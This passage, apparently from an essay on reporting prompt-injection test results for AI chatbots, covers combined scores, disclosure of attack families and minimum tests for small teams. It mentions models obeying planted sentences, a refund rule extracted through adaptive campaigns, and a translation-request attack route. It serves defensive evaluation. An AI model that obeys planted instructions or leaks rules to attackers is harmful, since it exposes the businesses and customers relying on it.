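Buyers comparing ten products want one number rather than ten tables like this, and if vendors don't supply it, somebody else will make one up. But a single score that combines security and usefulness can hide a serious failure in either one. In the SecFid results, undefended Llama 3.3 70B obeyed more than half of the planted sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B with Defensive Tokens dropped more than half of the content it should have kept, yet the average of security and fidelity is 72% for both.

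A better option is a short line at the top of the full report. For the shop, it could read: "An attacker with 15 attempts learned a refund rule in 9 of 40 campaigns; the bot mishandled 3.2% of ordinary messages; December 2026." A buyer can also set limits in advance, such as no improper refunds in 60 independent campaigns and no more than 2% of ordinary messages mishandled. The buyer then asks each vendor only whether it met them, which gives a yes or no without averaging different kinds of results.

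A more serious worry is that naming failures helps attackers. An attacker who read the shop's report would try a translation request first. The vendor can reduce this risk by publishing the rate for the worst family without naming it and giving customers the details privately. It can publish the details once it has fixed the failure. Working attack texts should go only to those who need them for repairs or retesting. OpenAI does something similar for its safeguards by publishing a summary and withholding an internal report with details that attackers could use. Private disclosure still has to reach exposed customers, who can't switch off a risky feature if they don't know about the problem.

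Cost is the best objection for small teams. Few can pay for an outside tester and 40 adaptive campaigns, and a recipe bot with nothing to hide doesn't need them. A reasonable minimum is:

- the prompt version, model version and date;
- the attacker, the number of attempts and what the developer didn't test;
- one run on held-out attacks, with the number of families and successes;
- the number of ordinary messages wrongly refused, out of at least 100;
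- every known failure that is still open.

One person can read 100 answers to attacks and 100 answers to customers in an afternoon. The results will be rough, since even no failures in 100 independent attacks is compatible with an ASR of 3%. A colleague who has read the prompt can then spend an hour trying to break it, and the developer can report this as an adaptive test with a one-hour budget. If nobody has done that, the developer can write "no adaptive test" so that readers don't assume there was one.
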